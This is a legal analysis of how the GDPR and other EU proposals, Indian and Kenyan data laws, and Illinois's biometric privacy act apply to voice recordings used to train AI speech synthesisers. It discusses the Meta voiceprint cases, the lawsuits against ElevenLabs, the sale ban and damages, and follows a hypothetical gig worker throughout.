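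The restored clause, Article 88bis, would allow companies to rely on a legitimate interest when processing personal data to develop and operate AI. The privacy group noyb, in *AI*, called this "digital expropriation" and argued that people's rights would generally outweigh AI companies' commercial interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the clause more narrowly. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the balancing test would remain as part of that legal basis. Cornelißen's reading follows the structure of the GDPR more closely, but noyb has reason to worry that companies would treat the clause as a general permission.

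The Council's text would also give workers a weaker right to object than the Commission proposed. It refers to the existing right in Article 21, which requires a person to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling grounds.

Even on noyb's reading, Article 88bis supplies only a legal basis. The platform in the running example would still have to explain why synthesis is compatible with the original purpose of recognition, unless the final law also changes the compatibility test. It might do so for research. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a superseded draft from February, would have treated reuse for research as compatible without applying the five factors. Such a rule would give the synthesiser company a strong reason to describe its training as research.

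The Council left the definition of personal data unchanged, but Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, calls the overall result a "relative definition". Cornelißen explains that under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people it relates to. It would become personal again if the recipient passed it to someone who could. This is close to existing case law. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised comments might not be personal data for a consultancy that received them without the means to identify their authors.

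A synthesiser company could argue that recordings labelled only with codes fall outside the GDPR under either version. This argument is weaker for voices than for written comments, because the company could try to identify a worker by comparing their speaker embedding with videos on social media. The main dispute would be whether such a search counts as a means the company is reasonably likely to use. The 2025 ruling left the platform's duties intact, so the platform must still tell workers who will receive their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

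The Council's text is stricter about special categories of data. Cornelißen reports that sensitive data could remain in training material only if it was there incidentally. Companies could not collect it deliberately and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. If a company set out to buy recordings of medical consultations, the sensitive data in them would hardly be incidental.

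The Council cannot open negotiations until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Stroebele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in October. For now, the worker in Lisbon can rely on the current GDPR.

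### Workers outside Europe

Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies that process data in the context of an office or other establishment in the EU, regardless of the worker's nationality or where the processing takes place. If a platform's Berlin office runs a recording project in Nairobi, the Kenyan workers have GDPR rights against the platform. They would normally have none against an American platform with no European establishment. But if that platform licensed the recordings to a synthesiser company in Paris, the French company would have to comply with the GDPR when it trained its model, and the workers would have rights against it.

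The GDPR also covers companies based outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It is less clear whether this protects a worker in Lisbon who records for a platform with no European office. The EDPB has advised that paying and managing staff does not count as offering them a service. A platform could argue that it is only buying recordings, while the worker could argue that the app offers a service by connecting people with paid jobs.

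Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, a company that relies on consent must state its purpose in a notice, and the consent covers only that purpose. A company may also use data for a specified purpose if the person volunteered it for that purpose and did not object. Neither route includes a compatibility test, and the Act has no general legitimate-interests basis. If the worker in the running example lived in India and the notice mentioned only a recogniser, the platform would normally need new consent for a synthesiser.

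The Act is therefore stricter than the GDPR on this point, but it contains a wide exemption for research and statistics. The exemption applies if the company follows government standards and does not use the data to make decisions about a particular person. A company training a general speech model could argue that it meets both conditions.

Indian workers also cannot yet rely on most of the Act. Rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to prepare, so the main duties are due to begin in May 2027. Until then, rules from 2011 require Indian companies to use sensitive personal information only for the purpose they collected it for. The 2011 rules count voice patterns as biometrics only in connection with authentication technology, so ordinary recordings of someone reading sentences may not be covered.

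Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 is already in force and uses almost the same language as the GDPR. Companies must collect data for explicit, specified and legitimate purposes and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The Act also covers foreign companies that process the data of people located in Kenya, even if they offer those people no service. A platform therefore could not argue that it falls outside the Act because it merely buys recordings from workers in Kenya.

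The Kenyan law may protect voices better than the GDPR does, because it lists voice recognition in its definition of biometric data and treats all biometric data as sensitive, whether or not the company intends to identify anyone. A speaker embedding computed for synthesis is therefore more likely to count as sensitive data under Kenyan law. Processing sensitive data outside Kenya requires the person's consent and appropriate safeguards, which could affect any platform that sends embeddings to a buyer abroad.

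Section 37 also forbids using personal data for commercial purposes without the person's express consent, unless another law authorises the use and the company disclosed it when collecting the data. Licensing the worker's recordings to a synthesiser company is plainly a commercial use, so the platform would have to argue that the worker expressly agreed to it in the terms of use.

In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency in return for scans of their eyes, had collected biometric data in breach of the Act. The court ordered the project to delete the data within seven days, under the supervision of the country's data protection commissioner.

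## When does a recorded voice count as a voiceprint in Illinois?

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR, but Illinois has a strict law on biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA, requires a private company to get signed consent, called a written release, before it collects certain data about a person's body or voice. People can sue under the Act without waiting for a regulator.

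If the worker in the running example lives in Chicago, BIPA could give them a claim against the platform or the synthesiser company even if neither broke a contract. But the Act covers voices only as "voiceprints", a term it does not define, so it is unclear whether two hours of recorded sentences would qualify.

### The wording of the Act

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which are retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", which is information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify someone. Most of the other identifiers are measurements of the body, which suggests that a voiceprint is also a measurement, such as a speaker embedding, and not the sound itself.

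The Act's exclusions support a broader reading. The Act excludes photographs, writing samples, written signatures and other items from its definition of biometric identifiers, but it does not list audio recordings among them. A worker could argue that legislators would have listed recordings if they had meant to exclude them. A company could answer that legislators had no need to list recordings because the definition never covered them.

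Legislators wrote "voiceprint" rather than "voice" in the Act, so they presumably meant something narrower than every recording. They explained in the Act that people can change a compromised Social Security number but not their biometrics. That concern also applies to recordings, though, since a clean clip is enough to clone a voice.

The definition affects which company needs a release from the worker, and when:

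| What counts as a voiceprint | The platform | The synthesiser company |
|---|---|---|
| Any recording of a person's voice | Needs a release before the worker starts reading | Needs a release before it receives the files |
| Data computed from a recording, such as a speaker embedding, that could identify the speaker | Needs a release only if it analyses the voices itself, for example to catch people with several accounts | Needs a release before it computes an embedding |
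| A recording held by a company that is able to identify the speaker from it | Probably needs a release, because it knows which account sent each file | May need a release, depending on its software and what else it knows about the speakers |

### Delgado v. Meta

Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, sued Meta in August 2023. She had dictated text messages, sent audio messages and made calls through Facebook's Messenger app, and she alleged that Meta had taken her voiceprint without a written release. Meta replied that she had described only recordings of her voice.

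Delgado could not see how Meta processed her voice, so she relied on public documents. Meta owned a 2020 patent on a way to compute a voiceprint from a user's speech and recognise the user from later audio. In one of the patent's examples, a device in Marsha's house identifies a visitor, Jan, from her voice and her social connection to Marsha, and selects advertisements for both of them. Meta had also told American users in a privacy notice that it might collect "voice recordings which may be used to identify you".

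Meta objected that a company can own a patent without using the invention, and said it had written the notice to comply with California law. Judge Susan Illston thought these points were better left for a later stage, and her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed Delgado's main claims to continue.

Illston followed several Illinois federal judges who had defined a voiceprint as data unique to a person that could be used to identify someone, so Delgado did not have to allege that Meta had actually identified her. Bloomberg Government's *State Privacy Laws Poised to Fight Unauthorized Voice Cloning* describes this as the general rule under BIPA. Illston did not decide whether a recording alone is enough, because Delgado had alleged more than that.

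Illston relied partly on a case about a McDonald's system that processed customers' speech at a drive-through. In 2022, the judge in that case also drew on a patent and found it reasonable to infer, "though far from proven", that the technology had collected a voiceprint. Both decisions, like Judge Oetken's ruling in the Lovo case, came before anyone had tested the evidence, so neither established that a company had taken anyone's voiceprint.

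### The Zellmer ruling

Later in 2024, Meta won a BIPA case about faces, *Zellmer v. Meta*, in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The plaintiff did not use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him, from which Facebook's software had computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing his face. The court examined how Meta created, used and stored face signatures and found no real dispute that the signatures could not identify anyone, so BIPA did not cover them.

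A synthesiser company would want a court to treat a speaker embedding the same way, since it is also a string of numbers. But the appeals judges relied on evidence about one system. Verification software uses speaker embeddings to recognise people, so a company that has the worker's embedding and another recording under the worker's name can often match them. The company would need to show that its embeddings work differently, or that it has nothing to compare them with. It might also cite research such as *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, which disputes that voices are unique biometric imprints.

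The *Zellmer* ruling also contains a sentence that helps people who sue. Citing an earlier Illinois decision, the judges accepted that even if a company never identifies someone from a face scan, "BIPA applies if it could".

Delgado and Meta both relied on *Zellmer* in their dispute over what evidence Meta had to produce. Delgado wanted to know what Meta could do with voice data. Meta had limited its answers to technology it had "set up" for the voices of Illinois users of Facebook and Messenger. It argued that BIPA did not apply merely because some other technology could "create" new data from a recording that could identify the speaker. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), Illston ordered Meta to give fuller answers but left the legal argument for later.

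Meta's argument is consistent with *Zellmer*, in which the appeals judges examined the face signatures and did not ask whether Meta could have used the photographs to create something more revealing. However, BIPA expressly excludes photographs, so the judges had little reason to consider whether a photograph could itself be a biometric identifier. BIPA has no such exclusion for audio recordings, so *Zellmer* is a less useful precedent for Meta in a case about voices.

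### The 2026 rulings on capability

Meta next asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which a court grants only if there is no real dispute about the important facts. Illston refused in May 2026. Her decision was under seal until June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that advises employers, describes her reasoning. She applied the sentence from *Zellmer*, so it did not matter whether Meta had used Delgado's voice data to identify her. Delgado had presented evidence that Meta could do so, including links between recordings and accounts, and "probabilistic matching systems", which estimate the likelihood that data belongs to a particular person. That evidence was enough to require a trial on whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data.

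Meta had also argued that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a person submits a voice sample under their own name, as bank customers do when they set up a voice check. Illston disagreed, because a company can connect a voice to a person in other ways. But she expressly declined to say when a "mere voice recording" becomes a voiceprint.

In June, Meta asked to appeal before the trial. According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta wanted the appeals court to decide whether a recording counts as a voiceprint merely because a company could convert it into a different kind of data that could identify the speaker when combined with other data.

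Meta reasonably objects to a broad test. Anyone can compute a speaker embedding from a clear recording with freely available software. If that were enough to make a recording a voiceprint, almost any Illinois business that stores voicemail might hold voiceprints, and the term would mean little more than "recording".

If Meta knows who sent an audio message only because of the account it came from, it has identified the sender without using their voice. A typed message from the same account would identify the sender just as well, though it contains no biometric data. Account links are more relevant when a company also has software that recognises voices, because it can then use the account to put a name to the voice.

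Meta's narrower test also has a drawback. It would let a company collect recordings and acquire tools to identify the speakers without asking anyone, as long as it had not yet run the tools on the recordings. The company would need a release before running them, but the speakers might have no way of knowing when it did.

In July, Illston refused to allow the early appeal. She said *Zellmer* had already supplied the controlling legal standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026). Meta will normally have to wait for a final judgment before appealing.

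These rulings carry limited weight in Illinois. Illston is a trial judge in California, and federal judges in Chicago do not have to follow her or the Ninth Circuit. The Illinois Supreme Court has the final say on what an Illinois statute means, and it has not yet defined "voiceprint".

### How Meta's terms defeated a different lawsuit

On 15 September 2026, another judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed a lawsuit by Nicholas Robinson, who alleged that Meta had collected his voiceprint when he made a call with Messenger. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026), Breyer found that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that he accepted them when he signed up for an account.

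The ruling does not conflict with Illston's, because Robinson lived in California and sued under an anti-hacking law instead of BIPA. Anti-hacking laws generally prohibit accessing computers or data without permission, so broad consent in a company's terms can defeat a claim. BIPA requires a company to explain in writing why it is collecting the data and for how long, and then to obtain a written release. A separate BIPA case continues, according to Kimery (2026) in *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*.

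Delgado had also accepted Meta's terms, which included a clause choosing California law. Meta argued in 2024 that this clause ruled out any claim under an Illinois statute, but Illston rejected the argument. California's main privacy law protects only California residents and mostly leaves enforcement to the state, so applying it would have left Delgado without BIPA's protections. In Illston's view, Illinois had a much stronger interest than California in whether Illinois residents could rely on BIPA.

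A federal court in Illinois reached the same result in *Hartman v. Meta*, another proposed class action about biometric data. DLA Piper's *Illinois law trumps Meta's California choice-of-law provision in BIPA class action* (2026) describes the decision as part of a growing body of similar rulings. A platform therefore probably cannot avoid BIPA just by choosing another state's law in its terms.

### Nine lawsuits over AI training

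Over three days in May 2026, a group of Chicago journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions in the city's federal court against companies including Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and ElevenLabs. Capitol News Illinois calls the cases a new frontier for BIPA, which plaintiffs have mostly used against companies that collected biometric data from their own employees or customers. The Chicago group says the companies trained AI on recordings its members had made for other audiences.

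Seven Illinois residents sued ElevenLabs. They include Carol Marin, a television journalist for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Their lawyers, Loevy & Loevy, allege in the *Complaint* (2026) that ElevenLabs took the plaintiffs' recordings from other companies' platforms, extracted a voiceprint from each one and used the voiceprints to build models that can clone a voice from a short sample. The lawyers estimate that the training data included hundreds of thousands of speakers.

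The complaint cites ElevenLabs' documents as evidence that the company handles biometric data. The company's privacy policy acknowledges that the law may treat users' voice data as biometric, and a notice for Californians describes analysing a person's speech to make "a distinct voice model". But these documents seem to be about people who use the service, and contain less about what ElevenLabs does with recordings it uses for training.

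The lawyers also argue that ElevenLabs knows how to ask permission. In November 2025, it opened a marketplace for famous voices, where living celebrities such as Michael Caine and the estates of dead ones must approve each commercial use. The marketplace shows that ElevenLabs can run a consent system, but not that it extracted voiceprints from anyone else's recordings.

### Is the voiceprint in the model?

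According to the complaint, the voiceprints are "encoded in or operationalized through the parameters" of ElevenLabs' models, the internal numbers that training adjusts, rather than stored in a database from which the company could delete them. The models allegedly reproduce the voiceprints in the speech they generate. The lawyers make almost the same claim about Google. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* quotes them as saying that "the biometric data and the product are the same thing".

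This claim matters because the plaintiffs want the court to make ElevenLabs destroy its models or retrain them without the disputed data. If the models contain no voiceprints, the plaintiffs have a much weaker case for destroying the models. They also want the company to reveal where its training recordings came from and to destroy the voiceprints.

How plausible the claim is depends on the model's design. The embeddings stored in a synthesiser like Deep Voice 2 come close to the ordinary meaning of a voiceprint if they can identify their speakers. In a zero-shot model, all the speakers influence the same parameters. Such a model can also imitate people who weren't in its training data, so a good imitation of Marin would not prove that it contains her voiceprint. Her lawyers would have a stronger argument if they could show that the model produced her voice without being given a sample of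 it.

The plaintiffs do not need to prove that a model contains their voiceprints to show that ElevenLabs collected them. Computing an embedding from a recording during training could be enough, even if ElevenLabs later deleted the embedding. But some zero-shot models work from sound units and never compute a separate speaker embedding. A company using such a model could argue that it never made a voiceprint, and the outcome might depend on whether the court accepted Illston's focus on what a company is able to do.

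### The defence that nobody's recordings were used

In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the claims against them. Both argued that the complaints contain no facts showing that any plaintiff's recordings were used in training, according to *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks. Google told Judge April Perry that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that nothing in the complaint shows that it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognise.

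Google's point about licences is weaker than the others, because a copyright licence from whoever uploaded a video is not a written release from the person speaking. The lack of evidence about particular recordings is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. They made their claims "on information and belief", meaning they believe the claims are true but have no direct knowledge.

Judges sometimes accept this when only the defendant has the relevant facts, and Illston did so in 2024. But Delgado knew that Meta had received her voice, because she had spoken into its app. Marin and the others have to infer that the training data included their recordings because those recordings were easy to obtain. A broadcaster with decades of public recordings can make that inference sound plausible, but many other recordings were available too.

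Neither judge appears to have ruled on these requests by early December 2026. If the cases continue, the companies may have to hand over lists of their training data and explain how their software processes voices. Kaamel, a company that analyzed the lawsuits, notes that courts have not directly decided when training on public recordings becomes voiceprint collection. The McDonald's and Delgado cases both concerned speech that went straight to the defendant's own system.

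### What a gig worker could prove

The worker in the running example could much more easily show where their recordings went. They have a task description and a record of payment, and the platform knows which account submitted each file. The platform's licence with the synthesiser company should identify the dataset. Some platforms, such as Kled, keep even more detailed records for their buyers. If the worker sued, a court could order the companies to produce documents like these.

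The worker would still have to prove that the synthesiser company used the files, and used them in a way that counts as collecting a voiceprint. Records of training runs could show which recordings the company used, and its code could show whether it computed speaker embeddings. A licence alone would prove neither, since a company can buy a dataset and then reject most of the audio.

The platform is easier to compare with Meta because it holds both the recordings and the names or payment details of the people who made them. If it also runs software to check whether two accounts belong to the same speaker, it can connect a voice to a person, and Illston's reasoning would probably apply. If it only stores labelled files, the worker would have to rely on the weaker argument about account links.

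A synthesiser company that received the files labelled with codes instead of names could argue that it was unable to identify anyone. The complaint against ElevenLabs gives this argument some support. To show that the case belongs in Illinois, the plaintiffs' lawyers emphasise that ElevenLabs took recordings from speakers whose names and Illinois connections were public, and contrast this with "passive receipt of an anonymized dataset assembled by a third party". That phrase describes the purchase in the running example quite closely, although the lawyers use it to argue about jurisdiction, not about what counts as a voiceprint.

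The worker could answer, as under the GDPR, that the company was able to search social media for a matching voice or ask the platform who the worker was. The company might reply that its licence bans identifying speakers. But if the test is whether the company was able to identify the worker, a promise not to identify anyone is less persuasive than evidence that it could not.

Marin and the others say in their complaint that ElevenLabs never asked them for permission. The worker, however, accepted the platform's terms, and the platform would probably argue that this was a written release. The worker's best reply would be that a document about training a speech recogniser did not disclose that anyone would collect voiceprints to build a synthesiser. That argument would be much weaker if the task description mentioned voiceprints and speech synthesis.

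Contract terms can also determine where the worker has to bring the claim. Clauses that choose another state's law have mostly failed to block BIPA claims, but American courts often enforce agreements to arbitrate. Neon's terms require arbitration and ban class actions, so an Illinois user with better evidence than the broadcasters might still have to pursue a BIPA claim alone.

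## Does Illinois law forbid selling and reusing voiceprints?

Section 15 of BIPA, the Illinois biometric law, forbids companies to sell voiceprints they hold, even with the person's consent. If a court accepts that the Act applies and that the platform in the running example holds the worker's voiceprint, the platform cannot lawfully license it to the maker of synthetic voices, whatever the worker signed. The companies' best defences are that they sold something other than a voiceprint or that they acted outside Illinois.

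### Notice and the written release

Section 15(b) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to tell a person in writing that it is collecting or storing their biometric data, for what specific purpose and for how long, and then to obtain a release. Both requirements apply whether the company captures a voiceprint itself, buys it or receives it through trade.

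The synthesiser company therefore needs a release too. It might be able to rely on a document the platform collected on its behalf, but that document would have to describe speech synthesis and state how long the use would last. The platform also may not have found the buyer yet when the worker started reading.

BIPA is less clear about whether a platform may itself reuse a voiceprint for a new purpose. Section 15(b) sets out what a company must do before it obtains a voiceprint, and BIPA has no equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test. If the platform used a worker's voiceprint to build its own synthesiser, the worker would argue that the release covered only the purpose stated in the notice. The platform would answer that it had obtained the voiceprint lawfully and that section 15(b) does not require a second release.

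A written release can be informed written consent, an electronic signature or, for employees, a release signed as a condition of employment. Legislators added electronic signatures in 2024 and defined them as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. Tapping a button or saying "I agree" into a microphone could qualify.

BIPA does not define "employee". Platforms usually describe their workers as independent contractors, as Appen does, so a platform that relied on the employment clause would weaken its position on wages and benefits. It may not need the clause, because nothing in section 15(b) stops a company from offering paid work only to contractors who sign a release, and the Act has no test for whether someone who needed the money could really refuse. The company must still give the required notice before anyone signs.

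A consent defence doesn't always end a case early. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge let a class action over workers' biometric data proceed against a trucking company, even though the classes might include temporary workers and people who had signed consent forms. In another case, Amazon argued that Alexa users had given informed consent while setting up its Voice ID feature. The judge let the claims continue but called it a "close call", according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. A platform whose task description never mentions voiceprints would have a weaker defence than Amazon's.

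### Keeping and protecting voiceprints

Section 15(a) requires a company that holds voiceprints to publish a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying them. The company must destroy them once it has satisfied its initial purpose for collecting them or within three years of the person's last interaction with it, whichever comes first.

The word "initial" could help the worker argue that the platform must destroy the voiceprint once the recogniser is finished, leaving it nothing to license. The platform might reply that its initial purpose was to build a catalogue of data for licensing, but it would be admitting to a plan that the sale ban forbids. The three-year limit is hard to apply to the synthesiser company, because a buyer that has never interacted with the worker has no last interaction to count from.

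Companies sometimes argue that they do not possess the data. Apple argued this in a case about its Photos app, which sorts pictures by the faces in them. On 30 September 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel held that encryption does not take data on Apple's own servers out of Apple's control. Apple's ability to lock, move or delete the data was enough for control, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). She left open whether Apple also controls the copies on users' devices and whether the data can identify anyone.

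Samsung had more success in a suit by phone and tablet users. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal in August. The users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data. A recording platform that stores voiceprints on its own servers is closer to Apple's position, and encrypting the voiceprints would probably not change that.

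Section 15(e) requires a company to protect voiceprints with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers. An Illinois user of Neon could try to invoke this rule over the security flaw that exposed users' data in 2025.

### A ban without a consent exception

Under section 15(c), a company that possesses a voiceprint may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it, with no exceptions. Section 15(d) allows a company to disclose a voiceprint only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person requested or authorised, another law requires it, or a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena.

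Legislators included a consent exception in the rule on disclosing voiceprints but not in the adjacent rule on selling them, so a court has little reason to add one to the sale rule. With the worker's consent, the platform could give the voiceprint to the synthesiser company for free, but it could not charge for it.

A platform could lawfully buy a worker's voiceprint and still have no right to resell it. Section 15(b) allows a company to "purchase" a voiceprint after notice and a release, so the platform might argue that some sales must be lawful too, but the lawful seller can be the worker. Read literally, section 15(c) might stop even the worker from selling, because the Act's definition of a "private entity" includes individuals, but a court would be unlikely to forbid people to sell their own data.

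The ban covers much less of the trade in speech data if recordings do not count as voiceprints. A platform that never analyses voices could then sell the audio without breaching section 15(c), and the buyer would create the voiceprint afterwards.

### What counts as profiting

Voice synthesiser companies usually sell access to a model that voiceprints may have helped to build, and rarely sell the voiceprints themselves. It is disputed whether a company that sells such access "otherwise profits" from the voiceprints.

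The leading cases concern Diversity in Faces, a dataset IBM made by measuring faces in photographs from Flickr. IBM offered it to researchers who wanted to reduce bias in facial recognition. In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM and several companies that had obtained it. Microsoft and Amazon replied that the suits did not show that the two companies had profited from the biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon and Microsoft move for dismissal of biometric privacy suit*.

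In 2021, Judge James Robart in Seattle dismissed the section 15(c) claim against Microsoft. He interpreted "otherwise profit" in line with selling, leasing and trading, which all involve giving someone else the data in return for something. Under his reading, a company breaches the ban if it gives another party access to biometric data in exchange for something of value. Using the data to improve a product does not breach the ban, unless the product incorporates the data so closely that selling the product also distributes the data.

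The same year, a federal judge in Chicago let a section 15(c) claim continue against Motorola Solutions and its subsidiary Vigilant Solutions. The companies sold police access to a searchable gallery of booking photographs, and the product could not work without the face data.

The platform's licence in the running example would meet Robart's test, because the synthesiser company pays for access to the voiceprint. The synthesiser company's own sales are harder to classify. If it sells a model that contains the worker's embedding, customers arguably receive the voiceprint. If it sells a named clone, the worker can argue that customers are paying for the features that make the voice identifiable. A general model trained on thousands of speakers looks more like Microsoft's improved product. Loevy & Loevy may have been thinking of this distinction when they equated the voiceprint with ElevenLabs'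 product.

Robart's interpretation leaves the most valuable reuse of a voice outside the ban. "Otherwise profit" could easily be read more broadly, but there is a good argument for his narrower interpretation. If any financial benefit counted, an employer that saved money with a fingerprint time clock would break the law even if every employee had signed a release, and the release procedure in section 15(b) would have little purpose for businesses. The Illinois Supreme Court has not yet decided the point.

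The plaintiffs also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Microsoft and Amazon had unfairly gained at their expense. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that the judges rejected this claim after the evidence showed that employees had not used the dataset to train or improve facial recognition. The synthesiser company could not use this defence if it had trained its model on the worker's recordings.

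### Suing over the sale alone

People who sue only over a sale may have to sue in state court. Clearview AI collected photographs from social media and sold police access to a face search tool. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI*, Illinois residents sued under section 15(c) alone and limited their proposed class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself.

In January 2021 the Seventh Circuit sent the case back to state court, as the residents wanted. Clearview had wanted it heard in federal court, but federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has a concrete injury. The judges regarded section 15(c) as a general rule against a market in biometric data, so a breach did not automatically injure each person whose data was sold. They did not hold that Clearview's sales were lawful. In Illinois courts, a person can sue over a violation of BIPA without showing any further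 injury.

The Seventh Circuit also suggested that someone could show a concrete injury by claiming, for example, that the sale deprived them of the chance to profit from their own data. A paid voice worker could make this claim more convincingly than someone whose holiday photographs ended up in a database. The Recording Club pays at least $4,000 to license a voice, a price the worker could have asked for.

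### From $5 billion to $10 million

A person who wins a BIPA case may recover their actual losses or a fixed amount, whichever is greater. The fixed amount is $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to stop.

Suppose the platform negligently collected 500 clips from each of 10,000 Illinois workers without valid releases. At $1,000 per violation, the damages would be $5 billion if every clip counted as a separate violation, or $10 million if each worker counted once.

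In 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court made the larger figure a realistic threat by holding in *Cothron v. White Castle*, a case about employees' fingerprints, that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. The court also invited legislators to clarify the damages, according to DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

Under an August 2024 amendment to the Act, a company that obtains the same biometric identifier from the same person several times by the same method commits a single violation of section 15(b), and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". The 500 clips would almost certainly count as one violation, even though software computes a slightly different embedding from each.

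The amendment did not mention lawsuits already under way. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, Reginald Clay alleged that the railway company had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. At $5,000 a scan, his claim could have been worth $7.5 million. The Seventh Circuit heard his case with two others and decided on 1 April 2026 that the limit applied to all three.

Chief Judge Michael Brennan's opinion relied on an Illinois rule for new laws that don't specify whether they apply to pending cases. Under that rule, procedural changes, including changes to remedies, apply retroactively, but changes to substantive rights and duties do not. Legislators had amended BIPA's damages provision but not the duties in section 15. Brennan concluded that the amendment "does not change BIPA's substantive standards of liability" (quoted in Business Law Today's *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*).

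The plaintiffs objected that *Cothron* had made every scan a violation, so the amendment wiped out millions of dollars in existing liability. According to *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, Brennan answered that *Cothron* decided only when a claim arises, not how many awards a person can receive. BIPA damages are discretionary, as Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) notes, so Clay never had a guaranteed right to $7.5 million, though the plaintiffs had reason to feel that they had lost more than a procedural advantage. That discretion also means a judge could award the worker less than $1,000.

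The ruling is a prediction of what the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and that court could still disagree. The ruling matters only for older cases, because the amendment plainly covers violations after August 2024.

The amendment limits awards only for collection under section 15(b) and disclosure under section 15(d). The disclosure limit applies separately to each recipient, so a platform that sent voiceprints to three buyers could owe each worker three awards. The amendment sets no express limit on awards for unlawful sales, poor security or a missing retention policy. The table counts the 10,000 workers' awards in different ways, at $1,000 each.

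| What earns an award | Total |
|---|---|
| Each clip | $5 billion |
| Each breached subsection of section 15, if the platform breached all five | $50 million |
| Each disclosure to a new recipient, with three buyers | $30 million |
| Each person, once | $10 million |

In their complaint against ElevenLabs, Loevy & Loevy ask for a separate award under each of the five subsections. Maatman and colleagues, who defend companies in such cases, read *Clay* as allowing at most $5,000 per person. A sentence in the opinion supports them, because Brennan wrote that a plaintiff with thousands of claims under section 15 gets at most one recovery. But the amendment sets one limit for collection and another for disclosure, which supports the plaintiffs. No plaintiff in *Clay* needed a ruling on the sale ban, so a court could treat Brennan's sentence as a loose summary.

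Total damages can still be large when each person gets only one award. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) put the possible damages in the Apple case at up to $32.5 billion, which would mean 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. Judge Rosenstengel has since removed one of the three classes. For the worker in the running example, $1,000 would be more than 55 times the $18 they earned, but few lawyers would take a case for that amount unless many workers sued together. New BIPA class actions fell in 2025 to their lowest level in at least eight years (Legal Newsline, 2026). The drop suggests that the amendment made these cases less attractive to bring.

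### When the worker, platform and buyer are in different places

Illinois courts apply BIPA only to conduct that takes place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Web Services Prevails in Illinois Biometric-Privacy Suit*, 2024). A speech dataset may pass through several states, so this limit could defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed.

The connection to Illinois decided the BIPA claims over the Diversity in Faces dataset. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had no direct dealings with the people in the photographs, and other organisations had collected the pictures and measured the faces. There was no evidence that any Amazon employee had downloaded or reviewed the dataset in Illinois. The judge in Microsoft's case thought that even storing encrypted pieces of the dataset on an Illinois server would have been too weak a connection.

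In a more recent case, *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services*, Illinois customers of the financial company John Hancock alleged that Amazon's call-centre service routed their phone calls and used technology from another company, Pindrop, to make voiceprints, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. In May 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld a ruling for Amazon because the alleged conduct had not happened in Illinois, as Mealey's' *3rd Circuit Panel Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Voiceprint Class Action* (2026) reports. The relevant servers were in Virginia. Amazon's lawyers concluded that a plaintiff's presence in Illinois is not enough to bring technology elsewhere under the Act, according to Beecher Local's *Biometrics privacy law's territorial reach limited, appeals court says* (2026).

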